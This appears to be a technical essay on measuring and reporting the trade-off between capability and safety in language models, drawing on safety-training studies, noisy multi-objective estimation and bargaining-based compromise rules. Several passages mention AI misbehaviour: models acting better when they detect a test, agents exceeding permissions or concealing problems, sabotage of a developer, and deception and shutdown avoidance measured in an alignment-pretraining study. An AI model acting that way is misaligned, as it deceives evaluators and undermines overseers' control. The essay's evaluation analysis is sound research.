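They tested 16 versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One was the original, and the others combined one of three training recipes with one of four methods for limiting the damage, or with no such method. The recipes were supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO or the reverse. Averaging the six general benchmarks for capability and the four safety benchmarks for safety gives an ideal point of (56.9, 89.2) and a nadir point of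 (42.9, 55.8). The model trained with both stages and projected gradients scored (55.0, 87.8), about 87% of the way from nadir to ideal on capability and 96% on safety. DPO with projected gradients, at (56.5, 78.9), dominates weight averaging after supervised fine-tuning, at (55.5, 73.6).

The capability nadir of 42.9 comes from a model that went through both stages with LoRA, another method that trains only a small number of added weights. It scored 1.4 points higher on safety and 12.2 points lower on capability than the projected version. Without this model, the capability nadir would be 51.8. Training a few added weights gave Xie and colleagues their best model, but here it produced the least capable of the 16, so the trade-off from a single technique depends on how a developer uses it.

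In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) restrict safety training to a few words. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding that direction to the model's activity produces a "teacher" that refuses everything. They then pick the 50 tokens whose probability the teacher raises most consistently, such as "illegal" and "unethical". They train the original model on 100 harmful requests to match the teacher on those tokens alone. When they applied the training to the whole vocabulary instead, the average score on a mathematics test and a programming test fell by 0.4 to 3.9 points on all four models.

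The table below gives the two points for the original models, SafeSteer and five rival methods. The first number in each pair is capability, averaged over five benchmarks, and the second is resistance. Two of the paper's averages do not match its individual results, so these are recalculated from the individual results.

| Original model | Ideal | Nadir | Versions on the front |
|---|---|---|---|
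| Qwen3-4B | (71.7, 99.1) | (71.4, 97.1) | original, BFPO, SafeSteer |
| Qwen2.5-7B | (69.5, 98.4) | (69.2, 96.3) | BFPO, SafeSteer |
| Llama-3.2-3B | (63.8, 97.3) | (57.8, 94.7) | original, SafeSteer, MoCAN |
| Llama-3-8B | (63.6, 97.5) | (63.0, 96.3) | original, SafeSteer, BFPO |

On three of the four models, capability varies by less than a point across the front. These narrow ranges partly reflect which versions are included, and a developer that includes only the versions it prefers will understate the trade-off. Li and colleagues also tried a variant of SafeSteer that rescales the probabilities of the 50 tokens, but rejected it because it reduced capability. On Qwen2.5-7B it scored 66.1 on capability and 99.8 on resistance, so nothing dominates it. Including it lowers the capability nadir from 69.2 to 66.1 and makes the range about ten times as wide.

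Developers can also act earlier, during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well to one model's training text. These documents made up about 1% of the text. In multiple-choice scenarios about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown, the model trained with the documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained without them. On scenarios that the documents did not cover, the rates were 6% and 40%. The model trained with the documents scored at most four points lower on average across seven capability benchmarks. After both models received the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates of misaligned choices were still 9% and 34%.

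### The same method in two laboratories

Li and colleagues also tested NSPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and got a very different result from its inventors, Niu and colleagues. The average success rate of harmful requests fell from 10.7% to 3.2% in the inventors' study, but went from 4.6% to 4.7% in Li and colleagues' test. With W-DOOR, the rate fell from 10.7% to 3.8% in the earlier study but rose from 4.6% to 8.9% in the later one.

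Differences in testing must explain part of the gap, since the two groups report different results even for the original model. Niu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge most of the answers, while Li and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model made to classify unsafe content. The original model also scored 74.8% in mathematics in one study and 24.8% in the other, probably because the groups posed the questions and checked the answers differently. Tuning may matter as well, because researchers usually know their own method best, and each group's own method had the best average resistance on this model. The ideal and nadir points of different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and benchmarks with the same names.

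### Which skills suffer

An average can also hide which skills got worse. Sun and colleagues report these changes, in percentage points, after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with nothing done to protect other skills.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | −12.4 | −24.0 |
| AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) | −10.6 | −11.8 |
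| GPQA (graduate-level science) | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| HHH (choosing helpful, honest and harmless answers) | −0.4 | −2.1 |

A developer that measured capability only by MMLU would report a loss of one or two points, while one that used IFEval would report a loss of 12 or 24. In Xie and colleagues' study, training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered scores by 71.2 points on a set of competition mathematics problems and by 14.1 on GPQA. Training that teaches a model to stop thinking early may be especially harmful to long calculations, though the study did not test this explanation.

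The skills a method protects also depend on the examples it uses. DPO alone lowered Qwen's SimpleQA score from 3.33% to 1.57%. Protecting the helpfulness gradient brought the score back only to 1.94%, compared with 3.17% for the truthfulness gradient. A developer can thus keep a published capability score high by protecting the skills the benchmark tests, while the model loses other skills that nobody measures.

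How the losses are combined matters as much. Sun and colleagues summarize their results as the average percentage change across all ten benchmarks, relative to the original model. On Qwen, projecting the gradients raised this average from 34.0% to 42.7% when they used both stages of training. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 points of that increase, because its rise from 0.53% to 3.03% equals 75% of the original model's score of 3.33%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual benchmarks. On MMLU, the model trained with projection scored 1.5 points lower than the one trained without it.

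### Fronts from checkpoints and filters

Developers can get more candidates from a training run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) compared 12 checkpoints of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, six from supervised fine-tuning and six from DPO. The training was meant to make the model place less weight on power, one of ten basic human values in a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For each checkpoint, they measured the gain on that target and the coupling, which is how strongly the model's shifts on the ten values moved together across test scenarios. Neither is a measure of capability. They regard coupling as a cost even when the other values change for the better, because it makes training less precise.

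Four of the 12 pooled checkpoints are on the front, two from each method. The ideal point has a gain of 0.125 and a coupling of 0.099, and the nadir point has a gain of −0.013 and a coupling of 0.131 (lower coupling is better). Chen and Shen write that supervised fine-tuning attains higher gain, but in their table the best supervised fine-tuning checkpoint gained 0.029, compared with 0.125 for the best DPO checkpoint. The last checkpoint of each run is off the front because an earlier one from the same run had both higher gain and lower coupling. A developer that keeps only the last checkpoint of each run could miss much better options, although the differences in coupling here are so small that noise could explain some of them.

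A filter around a finished model gives even more candidates, because developers can change its settings without any training. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts three filters around Alpaca-7B. One scores each answer for violence, weapons and self-harm, another for non-violent crime, defamation and breaches of privacy, and the third for the model's uncertainty. If any score exceeds its threshold, the user gets "Sorry, I can't answer that" instead. The method uses 500 examples to set thresholds that keep each filter's cost within a budget, and Joshi and colleagues check the results on another 500. They plot how the helpfulness of the remaining answers changes as each budget grows.

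Joshi and colleagues describe these curves as trade-offs between helpfulness and safety, but each budget in their formulas limits the unhelpfulness of the refusals that a filter causes, so a tighter budget lets more risky answers through. The curves compare the downsides of answering and refusing and do not show how much harm remains. Joshi and colleagues also note that every combination of thresholds is Pareto-optimal in their problem, so the strictest and loosest thresholds that the developer allows determine the nadir. Filters that block everything or nothing would raise the same difficulty as models that refuse every request or none.

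### Costs in computing and refusals

Safety methods can also require extra training time and computing, which capability benchmarks do not measure. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with Sun and colleagues' projected gradients, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. A developer pays for training once but for monitoring every time someone uses the model. The monitoring that OpenAI announced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to its computing costs.

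If minimizing compute is an objective, an unmonitored version of a model stays on the Pareto front however much safer the monitored version is, unless another system that uses as little compute dominates it. The nadir for safety is then no higher than the unmonitored version's safety score. Publishing the nadir would show readers how much of a product's safety depends on the monitor, which is useful to know if the monitor can fail.

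The effect of unnecessary refusals on capability is harder to estimate from published results. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 differ in much more than their safeguards, so the small gap between them in Anthropic's test of coding agents is weak evidence that extra refusals reduce capability only slightly. Running one model with a safeguard on and then off would isolate the effect better.

### When safety and capability both rise

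There may be no trade-off to report if better training can improve safety and capability together, and several results suggest it can. Safety training raised the scores of Anthropic's early 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on some capability tests. Xie and colleagues' QLoRA model beat the original on both the safety and capability averages, as did BFPO and SafeSteer on Qwen2.5-7B in Li and colleagues' tests.

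These cases show that the original model was not Pareto-optimal, but a trade-off can remain even after both objectives improve, as it can in Young's theoretical model. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary SafeSteer beats the original model on both resistance and capability, but moving from it to the rejected variant raises resistance by 1.4 points and lowers capability by 3.0.

Some of BFPO's joint gains may also have come from the large amount of general-purpose data it mixes in, rather than from safety training. A fair test would include a model trained on the same general data without the safety examples. SafeSteer avoids that problem because it trains on harmful requests alone, but the 0.3-point rise in its capability average combines a 2.4-point gain in grade-school mathematics with a 2.0-point loss in instruction following. If each benchmark is treated as a separate objective, the original model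 is still on the Pareto front.

Training for capability can also reduce safety. The model s1.1-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained to reason at length. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it solved 81.4% of competition mathematics problems, up from 19.2% for the original model, but its average safety score was 38.3, down from 82.8. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that advanced reasoning models are often as vulnerable as other models, or more so, in safety, robustness and privacy.

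Still, the objection is right that the loss of capability can be small. With the best methods in these studies, it often averages less than a point. A developer that says it had to give up a lot of capability for safety should be able to show that it tried such methods. If its published nadir for capability is high, the claim would be hard to believe.

### From small open models to frontier models

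The evidence on whether larger models lose less capability is mixed. Xie and colleagues repeated their experiment on s1.1-32B. On the three reasoning benchmarks common to both sizes, training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered scores by an average of 46.6 points at seven billion parameters and 26.3 at 32 billion. With the rewritten examples, the loss was 9.2 points at the smaller size and 8.8 at the larger, which gives no sign that it disappears in larger models. Sun and colleagues found no steady trend with size. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the IFEval score by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at three billion and 7.0 at seven billion.

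Canale studied a related quantity, the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety standard, and modelled it as

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the model's size. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, $\alpha$ was −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated dispositions. An exponent of 0.48 means that a model ten times as large needs about three times the effort, so the effort grows more slowly than the model. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain for Canale to say whether scale helps.

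Canale also gives a reason not to extend these lines to frontier models. If the total effort is a sum of several such terms, the term with the largest exponent eventually dominates, even if it is negligible in small models. For example, $100N^{0.5} + N^{1.5}$ grows roughly like $N^{0.5}$ when $N$ is 1 and like $N^{1.5}$ when $N$ is 10,000. Extrapolating from small models would therefore underestimate the effort needed for large ones. The slopes for both false answers and risky dispositions did rise toward 1 at the larger sizes. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

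Most of these studies measure safety by whether a model refuses a single harmful request, and capability by school mathematics, exam questions and short programs. Frontier developers also worry about agents that work for hours, exceed their permissions or conceal problems, and none of the fronts above includes such behaviour. The sizes of the losses therefore can't be applied to frontier models. The finding that some training methods cause much larger losses than others is more likely to apply, because it appears across several model families and very different techniques.

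Frontier developers would have to measure their own fronts, which is expensive if every point requires a new model. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in Tice and colleagues' study took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an AI data-centre chip. But Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of training captured most of the benefit. Later changes, saved checkpoints and adjustable filters would give a developer many more candidates for the same money, though all would be variations on one original model.

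## Estimating the two points from a few noisy model evaluations

Saved checkpoints and adjustable filters give a developer more candidates, but it will still have scores for only a few of the models it could have produced, and those scores will contain errors. Most of the optimization methods above assume that scores are exact and that further evaluations are easy to run. When each new point on the front requires a training run, three kinds of error matter. The developer may never train the models that determine the ideal or the nadir. Each test has a limited number of questions, so chance affects every score. The test may also be a poor measure of safety, and more questions of the same kind would not fix that.

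### Why the highest score is too high

A benchmark score is an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of that kind. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) treats a noisy score as an expected score plus an error that averages zero, and looks for the Pareto front of the expected scores. If a model answers a share $p$ of such questions correctly, its score on $n$ random questions has a standard error, or typical error, of

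$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 questions and 80% accuracy, this is about 1.8 points.

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each answers its own 500 random questions. Their average score will be close to 80, but the developer takes the ideal point from the highest score. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the reported ideal is about 2.8 points too high on average. With true scores $\mu_x$ and errors $\varepsilon_x$, the general rule is

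$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_x (\mu_x + \varepsilon_x)\right] \ge \max_x \mu_x.$$

On average, the highest observed score overestimates the best model's true score. It is never below the best model's own observed score, whose error averages zero, and it is higher whenever noise lifts another model above the best one. The average excess grows with the number of close competitors, from 1.0 point for two equally good models to 4.5 points for a hundred. It nearly vanishes if one model is far ahead.

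Klikovits and Arcaini (2021), in *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation*, show the same effect along a whole front. They ran an evolutionary algorithm for 100 rounds on a standard two-objective problem and added random noise to every score. The reported front lay well beyond the true one, and the average distance between a solution's reported and expected scores was larger than the standard deviation of the noise. The solutions were still fairly good, with expected scores close to the true front. In *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011), the reported front also consisted of lucky outliers, and at higher noise levels re-evaluating the same solutions did not reproduce it.

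The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh questions. Its new score has no selection bias, because the developer did not use those questions to choose it. Klikovits and Arcaini designed their method for driving simulations that take one or two minutes each, which made many repeats impractical. Five extra runs at each of 1,000 steps would have added 80 to 160 hours. They instead average each score with those of similar solutions. A language-model developer can usually run the extra tests, since another 500 questions cost far less than another model.

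### Questions that all the models share

Developers normally give every model the same questions. An unusually easy set raises all the scores together, which gives no model an advantage over another. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the selection bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.5, the ideal in the example is 1.9 points too high on average instead of 2.8.

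The models' scores still share some error, which comparing the models can't reveal. But this error moves the ideal and the nadir in the same direction, so the distance between them is more accurate than it would be with separate questions. A developer that wants to report the size of a trade-off should use the same questions for every model, then use new questions to check the level of the best score.

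### When a search misses the ideal

Noise makes the estimated ideal point too high, while missing models make it too low. These errors can partly offset each other, but they won't necessarily cancel. *Enhanced Ideal Objective Vector Estimation for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that missing solutions can be a serious problem even when every score is exact. Evolutionary algorithms usually estimate the ideal point from the best scores they find, which fails when most solutions are far from the front or near its middle.

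Their remedy adds a separate search for each objective, giving that objective nearly all the weight and the average of the others a small weight $\alpha$. The search can fall short on its main objective only if gains on the others make up for it. If every objective has the same range on the front, the average gain cannot exceed that range, so an exact search would fall short of the ideal by at most $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ of the range. Zheng and colleagues set this limit at 5%.

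They tested three algorithms with and without the extra searches on 16 deliberately difficult problems, running each combination 30 times. Each run had a budget of 200,000 evaluations for problems with two objectives and 400,000 for those with three. The extra searches used between 10% and 57% of this budget and did not increase it. They significantly reduced the error in 46 of the 48 comparisons. On the first problem, the average error fell from 5–18% of the front's range to about 1% or less.

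A developer that trains only balanced candidates for release is likely to make the same mistake as the unaided algorithms. It would do better to use one training run per objective to push that objective as far as it will go. With two objectives, those runs also give the nadir if they reach the true extremes.

### Two opposite errors in the nadir

Missing some models usually makes the estimated nadir look too good, as when the payoff table missed E. Noise can cause the same error by misdirecting the search. In an experiment in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021), the noise had a standard deviation of 5% of each objective's range. An algorithm that treated the observed front as the true one produced clusters of similar solutions and missed one corner of the true front. A version that accounted for the noise covered the front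 much better.

Noise can also make the nadir look too bad by making a dominated model appear Pareto-optimal. Suppose the developer with models P, Q and R has a fourth, V, whose true scores are (89, 15). P, at (90, 40), dominates it. If each model answers 500 separate capability questions, V will outscore P about 30% of the time. When that happens, V appears to be the most capable model, and the safety part of the nadir drops from 40 to about 15. Q's position on safety then rises from 73% to 81%, which again makes the released model look better than it should.

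The mistake can also affect which model the developer releases. If V scores 91 and P scores 90, a developer that prioritizes capability might release V and give up 25 points of safety for a capability gain that does not exist. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) argues that tests of search algorithms should count such selection errors, which common performance measures handle poorly.

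Training more models can reveal a true extreme that was missed, but it doesn't necessarily remove false ones, because each new dominated model could also get a lucky score. With ten models like V instead of one, the chance that at least one outscores P is about 77%. Algorithms that keep an archive of the best solutions found so far have the same weakness. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) points out that noise easily puts a wrong solution into the archive.

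Lengthening the test from 500 to 5,000 questions helps more, reducing the chance that V alone outscores P to about 5%. But if V's true capability were exactly 90, it would outscore P about half the time at any test length.

The trade-off bound also helps exclude models that get onto the front by luck, because they usually have what the bound is meant to exclude, a tiny advantage on one objective and a large deficit on another. V scores 25 points below P on safety, so with a bound of 10 it would stay on the front only if it outscored P by at least 2.5 points on capability. With 500 questions, the chance of that is about 4%, whereas V's chance of getting onto the front without the bound is 30%.

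### Simulating models that nobody trained

*Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part*, by Gaudrie and colleagues, uses Gaussian processes to predict the scores of untested options from the scores of similar tested ones. The predictions become less certain as the tested options become less similar to the untested ones. For an AI developer, an option might be a training recipe described by its share of safety examples and its length of training.

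Gaudrie and colleagues fit one such model to each objective. They select up to 5,000 untested options that are likely to affect the ideal or the nadir, then simulate a plausible set of scores for them many times. In each simulation they remove the dominated options, which leaves one possible front $F^{(k)}$, and record its best and worst score on each objective. The estimates are the medians of these records. With higher scores better,

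$$\hat z_i^{\text{ideal}} = \operatorname*{median}_k \; \max_{y \in F^{(k)}} y_i, \qquad \hat z_i^{\text{nadir}} = \operatorname*{median}_k \; \min_{y \in F^{(k)}} y_i.$$

Unlike reading the two points off the observed front, this method can correct for missing models, because the simulated extremes can go well beyond anything the developer has observed.

In an example run with three objectives, these estimates were closer to the true points than estimates from two other ways of choosing which options to simulate. Gaudrie and colleagues also ran a broader but indirect test. They gave a search algorithm different versions of the nadir and scored how much of the central part of the true front it recovered, with 1 as a perfect score. They averaged ten runs on each of two standard problems.

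| Nadir given to the search | P1 problem, 20 evaluations | ZDT1 problem, 60 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| From the observed front, slightly extended | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| From simulated fronts | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| True nadir | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Simulation helped a lot on ZDT1, where the early observations misrepresented the front. It did worse than the observed front on P1, which has a second, false front that can cause errors in the statistical model. Ten runs is a small sample, and the results varied a lot between runs, but the table is still a good reason to check a simulated nadir against real models before publishing it.

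The method also treats the observed scores as exact, so a developer would have to add measurement noise to the statistical model. The median it reports doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The spread of the simulated points could provide an interval, but its accuracy would depend on whether scores change as smoothly with the recipe as the Gaussian process assumes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Optimization* (2020) notes that researchers rarely discuss how uncertain the results of such searches are, even with one objective.

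In *Random Pareto front surfaces*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024) describe the uncertainty of an entire front. They draw straight lines outward from a reference point and measure how far along each line the front lies. For example, one line from the reference point (0, 0) contains the points where capability and safety are equal. P matches or beats the points on this line on both scores up to (40, 40), Q up to (70, 70) and R up to (50, 50), so the front lies at (70, 70). If the scores are uncertain, so is the distance to the front, which then has an average and quantiles. A developer could draw a band between the 5% and 95% quantiles in every direction.

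Such a band would show how good the available compromises might be, and lines close to an axis would show how uncertain the ideal is. The nadir is harder to read from the band because the surface continues straight down from P towards the capability axis and doesn't show where the real models end. Tu and colleagues also use "nadir" for the worst score of any feasible option, so their reference point is not the nadir defined here.

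Two other methods have narrower uses. *NOSTRA* (2025) simulates fronts from sparse, noisy data to estimate the probability that each option is Pareto-optimal, which would help with a doubtful case like V. *ROBBO* (2025) derives the smallest number of points on the front needed to guarantee a chosen accuracy in estimating it. A developer could use that number to plan training runs only if it knew the resulting models would be on the front.

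### Confidence intervals for tested models

A developer can make firmer statements if it limits them to models it has tested. Zhao and Eckman (2026), in *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability*, give a method that keeps every Pareto-optimal option in a tested set with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It starts with a confidence interval for every score of every option, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true scores at once with that confidence. It then drops an option only if another option would dominate it even with its scores at their upper limits and the other option's scores at their lower limits.

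If all the intervals are correct, this test keeps every truly Pareto-optimal option. When the errors are dependent, for example because the evaluations share questions, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the intervals. This Bonferroni correction tends to make the intervals somewhat wider than necessary.

Zhao and Eckman tested a version of the method on a simulated queueing network with 1,001 possible designs. The goal was to find the design with the least idle time among those that kept waiting times below a limit, which has the same form as choosing the most capable model above a safety threshold. In 1,000 repetitions, the method always kept the true best design, and it kept about 54 designs on average. Their adaptation of a rival method, which resamples the data, kept only 12 on average. Its shorter lists may look more precise, but they included the best design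 in only 95 of the repetitions.

The same intervals also give limits for the ideal and nadir points. Let $\ell_i(x)$ and $u_i(x)$ be the lower and upper limits for model $x$ on objective $i$. For the tested models,

$$\max_x \ell_i(x) \le z_i^{\text{ideal}} \le \max_x u_i(x), \qquad \min_{x \in X_{\text{kept}}} \ell_i(x) \le z_i^{\text{nadir}} \le \min_{x \in X_{\text{sure}}} u_i(x).$$

Here $X_{\text{kept}}$ contains the models the method keeps, and $X_{\text{sure}}$ contains the models that no other tested model could dominate, wherever the true scores lie within the intervals.

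Suppose P, Q, R and V each answer 500 capability questions and 500 harmful requests, and their observed scores happen to equal their true ones. There are eight scores, so each interval needs a confidence of about 99.4% and extends 2.73 standard errors either way. P's capability is then between 86 and 94 and V's is between 85 and 93. These intervals overlap, so the method cannot drop V. P, Q and R are certain to be on the front.

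| | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal point | 86 to 94 | 92 to 98 |
| Nadir point | 44 to 56 | 11 to 46 |

The interval for the safety nadir is 35 points wide, about three times as wide as any of the others, because the developer does not know whether V is on the front. If V is on the front, the nadir is V's safety score, between 11 and 19. Otherwise it is P's, between 34 and 46, so values between 19 and 34 are impossible. Readers would learn more from seeing both cases than from one wide interval or its midpoint.

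The developer would need about 28,000 questions for each model to separate the two capability scores by this method. Directly comparing the models' answers to the same questions might take fewer. If the models were equally capable, no number of questions would be enough. Zhao and Eckman likewise note that borderline cases generally remain undecidable even with unlimited data.

### What a handful of checkpoints can support

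These intervals apply only to the four tested models. Adding models that the developer could have trained but didn't can raise the ideal but not lower it, so its lower limit of 86 for capability also holds for this larger set, with the same confidence. The upper limit of 94 and both limits for the nadir may not hold for the larger set.

A developer with only a few checkpoints could therefore justify reporting a lower bound on the ideal point, as well as intervals for both the ideal and nadir points of a named list of models. It could also report a simulated estimate for models it has not trained, as long as it stated the assumptions. It could not justify an unqualified interval for the nadir point of its whole feasible set.

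The checkpoints may also come from a single training run. Repeating the run with a different random order of examples would give slightly different models, and retesting the same checkpoints does not measure this variation. If the variation between runs has a standard deviation of 2 points and the test has a standard error of 1.8, the combined error is about 2.7. Claims about a training recipe need this combined error, but the test error is enough for claims about the saved checkpoint, which is what customers would use.

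### Errors in the safety test

All these intervals describe scores on the test, which may differ from actual safety. Suppose an automated judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. P's true safety score of 40 then becomes 45.2, and R's 95 becomes 93.6. The range shrinks from 55 points to 48.4, so the trade-off looks smaller than it is. Adding questions would narrow the intervals but not correct this error. If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, the developer can estimate the two error rates and correct for them, provided these rates are the same for all the models.

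Other faults are harder to correct. The test requests may not resemble what attackers try, or a model may behave better when it detects a test. The two laboratories that tested the original Qwen2.5-7B model got resistance scores about six points apart, and a confidence interval around either score might not have suggested such a gap. These errors occur even when everyone is trying to measure safety fairly, and developers can also choose tests that favour their models.

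### Rare catastrophic failures

Rare failures are the hardest part of either point to estimate, because a test of ordinary size will probably contain none. Suppose P fails catastrophically once in 10,000 requests and R once in a million. P has a 95% chance of showing no failures in a test of 500 requests. If neither model fails, both get perfect scores, and the ideal and nadir coincide on this objective if no other model does worse. Yet at ten million requests a day, P would fail about 1,000 times and R about 10.

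The relative error of an estimated failure rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. An error of 20% therefore requires about 25 failures, or about 250,000 requests to P and 25 million to R. The judge would also have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, 10,000 requests to P would produce about 200 false alarms and one real failure.

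A developer can make failures more common by testing under unusually difficult conditions, such as persistent attacks, so it may take far fewer requests to find out which model is more fragile. But to convert the result into a failure rate in ordinary use, the developer has to estimate how often those conditions arise. There may be no data for that estimate if the concern is that a model might sabotage its developer in a situation nobody has yet seen.

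If four models each handle 500 requests without a failure, the developer can still give an upper limit, saying with 95% confidence that none of them has a failure rate above about 0.9% on requests like those in the test. At ten million requests a day, a model with a failure rate at that limit would have nearly 90,000 catastrophic failures daily.

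## Choosing a compromise from the two points

Even with exact ideal and nadir points, a developer still has to choose which model to release. A developer that can't say how much capability a point of safety is worth could use a fixed rule to choose. The usual rules use normalized scores, which run from 0 at the nadir to 1 at the ideal. The score of model $x$ on objective $i$ is written $n_i(x)$. The normalized capability and safety scores are (1, 0) for P, (0.5, 0.73) for Q and (0, 1) for R.

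### Four rules

One rule picks the model closest to the ideal point. Yu introduced it in 1973 in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, where the distance from the ideal stands for a group's regret about a decision. Yu and Milan Zeleny developed the idea into compromise programming. The version without stated weights is the method of the global criterion:

$$\min_{x \in X} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl(1 - n_i(x)\bigr)^p \right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

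With $p = 1$ the rule adds up the shortfalls, and with $p = 2$ it uses straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest shortfall counts for more, and at $p = \infty$ it is the only one that counts. Freimer and Yu (1976), in *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, interpret a small $p$ as emphasizing the group's total benefit and a larger $p$ as giving more weight to individual regrets. They also give an example to show that this pattern rarely holds for groups of more than two people.

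Another rule picks the model whose lowest normalized score is highest:

$$\max_{x \in X} \; \min_{i} \; n_i(x).$$

A model's lowest normalized score is 1 minus its largest shortfall, so choosing the model whose lowest score is highest always gives the same result as the closest-to-ideal rule at $p = \infty$.

A developer could also get as far as possible from the nadir:

$$\max_{x \in X} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i(x)^p \right)^{1/p} \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

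The constraint is necessary because a model can be far from the nadir on the wrong side. The failed training run S, at (20, 10), has a straight-line distance of 0.93 from the nadir, compared with 0.88 for Q. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl describe this rule as conservative because it is meant to avoid the worst outcomes, but they warn that it tends to pick extremes. P and R are each 1 from the nadir, so they tie ahead of Q. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl suggest the best-worst-case rule as a remedy.

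The last rule picks the point where a straight line from the nadir to the ideal meets the front. All the normalized scores are equal at that point. No model in the example lies on the line, so the rule must be extended before it can choose one.

### Which rules can return a dominated model

The distance rules return a Pareto-optimal model when $p$ is finite, because improving one objective without worsening another reduces the distance to the ideal or increases the distance from the nadir. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl's proof for the ideal assumes that no model scores above the reference point. If the developer has underestimated the ideal, a worse model can be closer to it than a better one.

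The guarantee is weaker at $p = \infty$, and therefore under the best-worst-case rule. No other model can beat the chosen one on every objective, but one may match it on some objectives and beat it on the rest. For example, a model scoring (70, 75) has the same lowest normalized score as Q, 0.5 on capability, so the rule ranks them equally even though Q dominates it. A unique winner is always Pareto-optimal. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl also prove that with two objectives and a convex set of attainable scores, meaning one without dents or gaps, every winner is Pareto-optimal. They give a counterexample with three objectives.

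The point where the line from nadir to ideal meets the front is Pareto-optimal by definition. Researchers disagree about what to do when the line misses the front. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization* finds the point on the front closest to the line and projects it onto the line. The projected point is a target for a search and need not be on the front, so a developer would have to release the model closest to the line. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) uses the best-worst-case rule instead. It shows a front on which the closest point is a poor choice, because another point matches it on one objective and does much better on the other.

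Which option is closest to the line can also depend on the units. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization* gives an example with three objectives, where lower scores are better and the option at (0.5, 0.55, 0.5) is closest to the line. Multiplying the first two objectives by three makes the option that was at (0.5, 0.5, 0.6) the closest. The best-worst-case rule picks the first option in either set of units.

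### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The line rule comes from bargaining theory. Two people can reach any of a set of agreements, and if they fail to agree, each gets a fixed outcome called the disagreement point. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that only one way of choosing an agreement satisfies these four axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** Neither person could gain without the other losing.
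- **Symmetry.** If the two people are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance.** Changing the zero or the unit of one person's benefit does not change the agreement.
- **Individual monotonicity.** Suppose the first person's best possible outcome stays the same, but for every level they might demand, the second person can now get at least as much as before. Then the second person doesn't end up with less.

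The solution is the point where the line from the disagreement point to the ideal meets the front. Each person then gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain. This is the line rule when the nadir is the disagreement point.

The theorem assumes people can also agree on mixtures, such as tossing a coin between two options. A developer could mix models by sending about 81% of requests to Q and 19% to P. The average scores would be 73.7 for capability and 72.6 for safety, each 59% of the way from nadir to ideal. But the average safety score would overstate the protection against attackers, who could repeat a harmful request until P answered it.

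The line rule has no axiomatic basis for three or more objectives, as Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021) state in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*. However, Imai (1983) had already used axioms to characterize a modified version for any number of people in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*. This version maximizes the lowest normalized score, then the second lowest, and so on. It breaks the tie between Q and the model at (70, 75) in favor of Q, because Q's other score is higher.

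### A developer that bargains with nobody

A developer choosing between its own models has no opponent, so each axiom needs a different justification than it has in bargaining. Pareto optimality is the easiest to justify, since a developer has no reason to release a dominated model.

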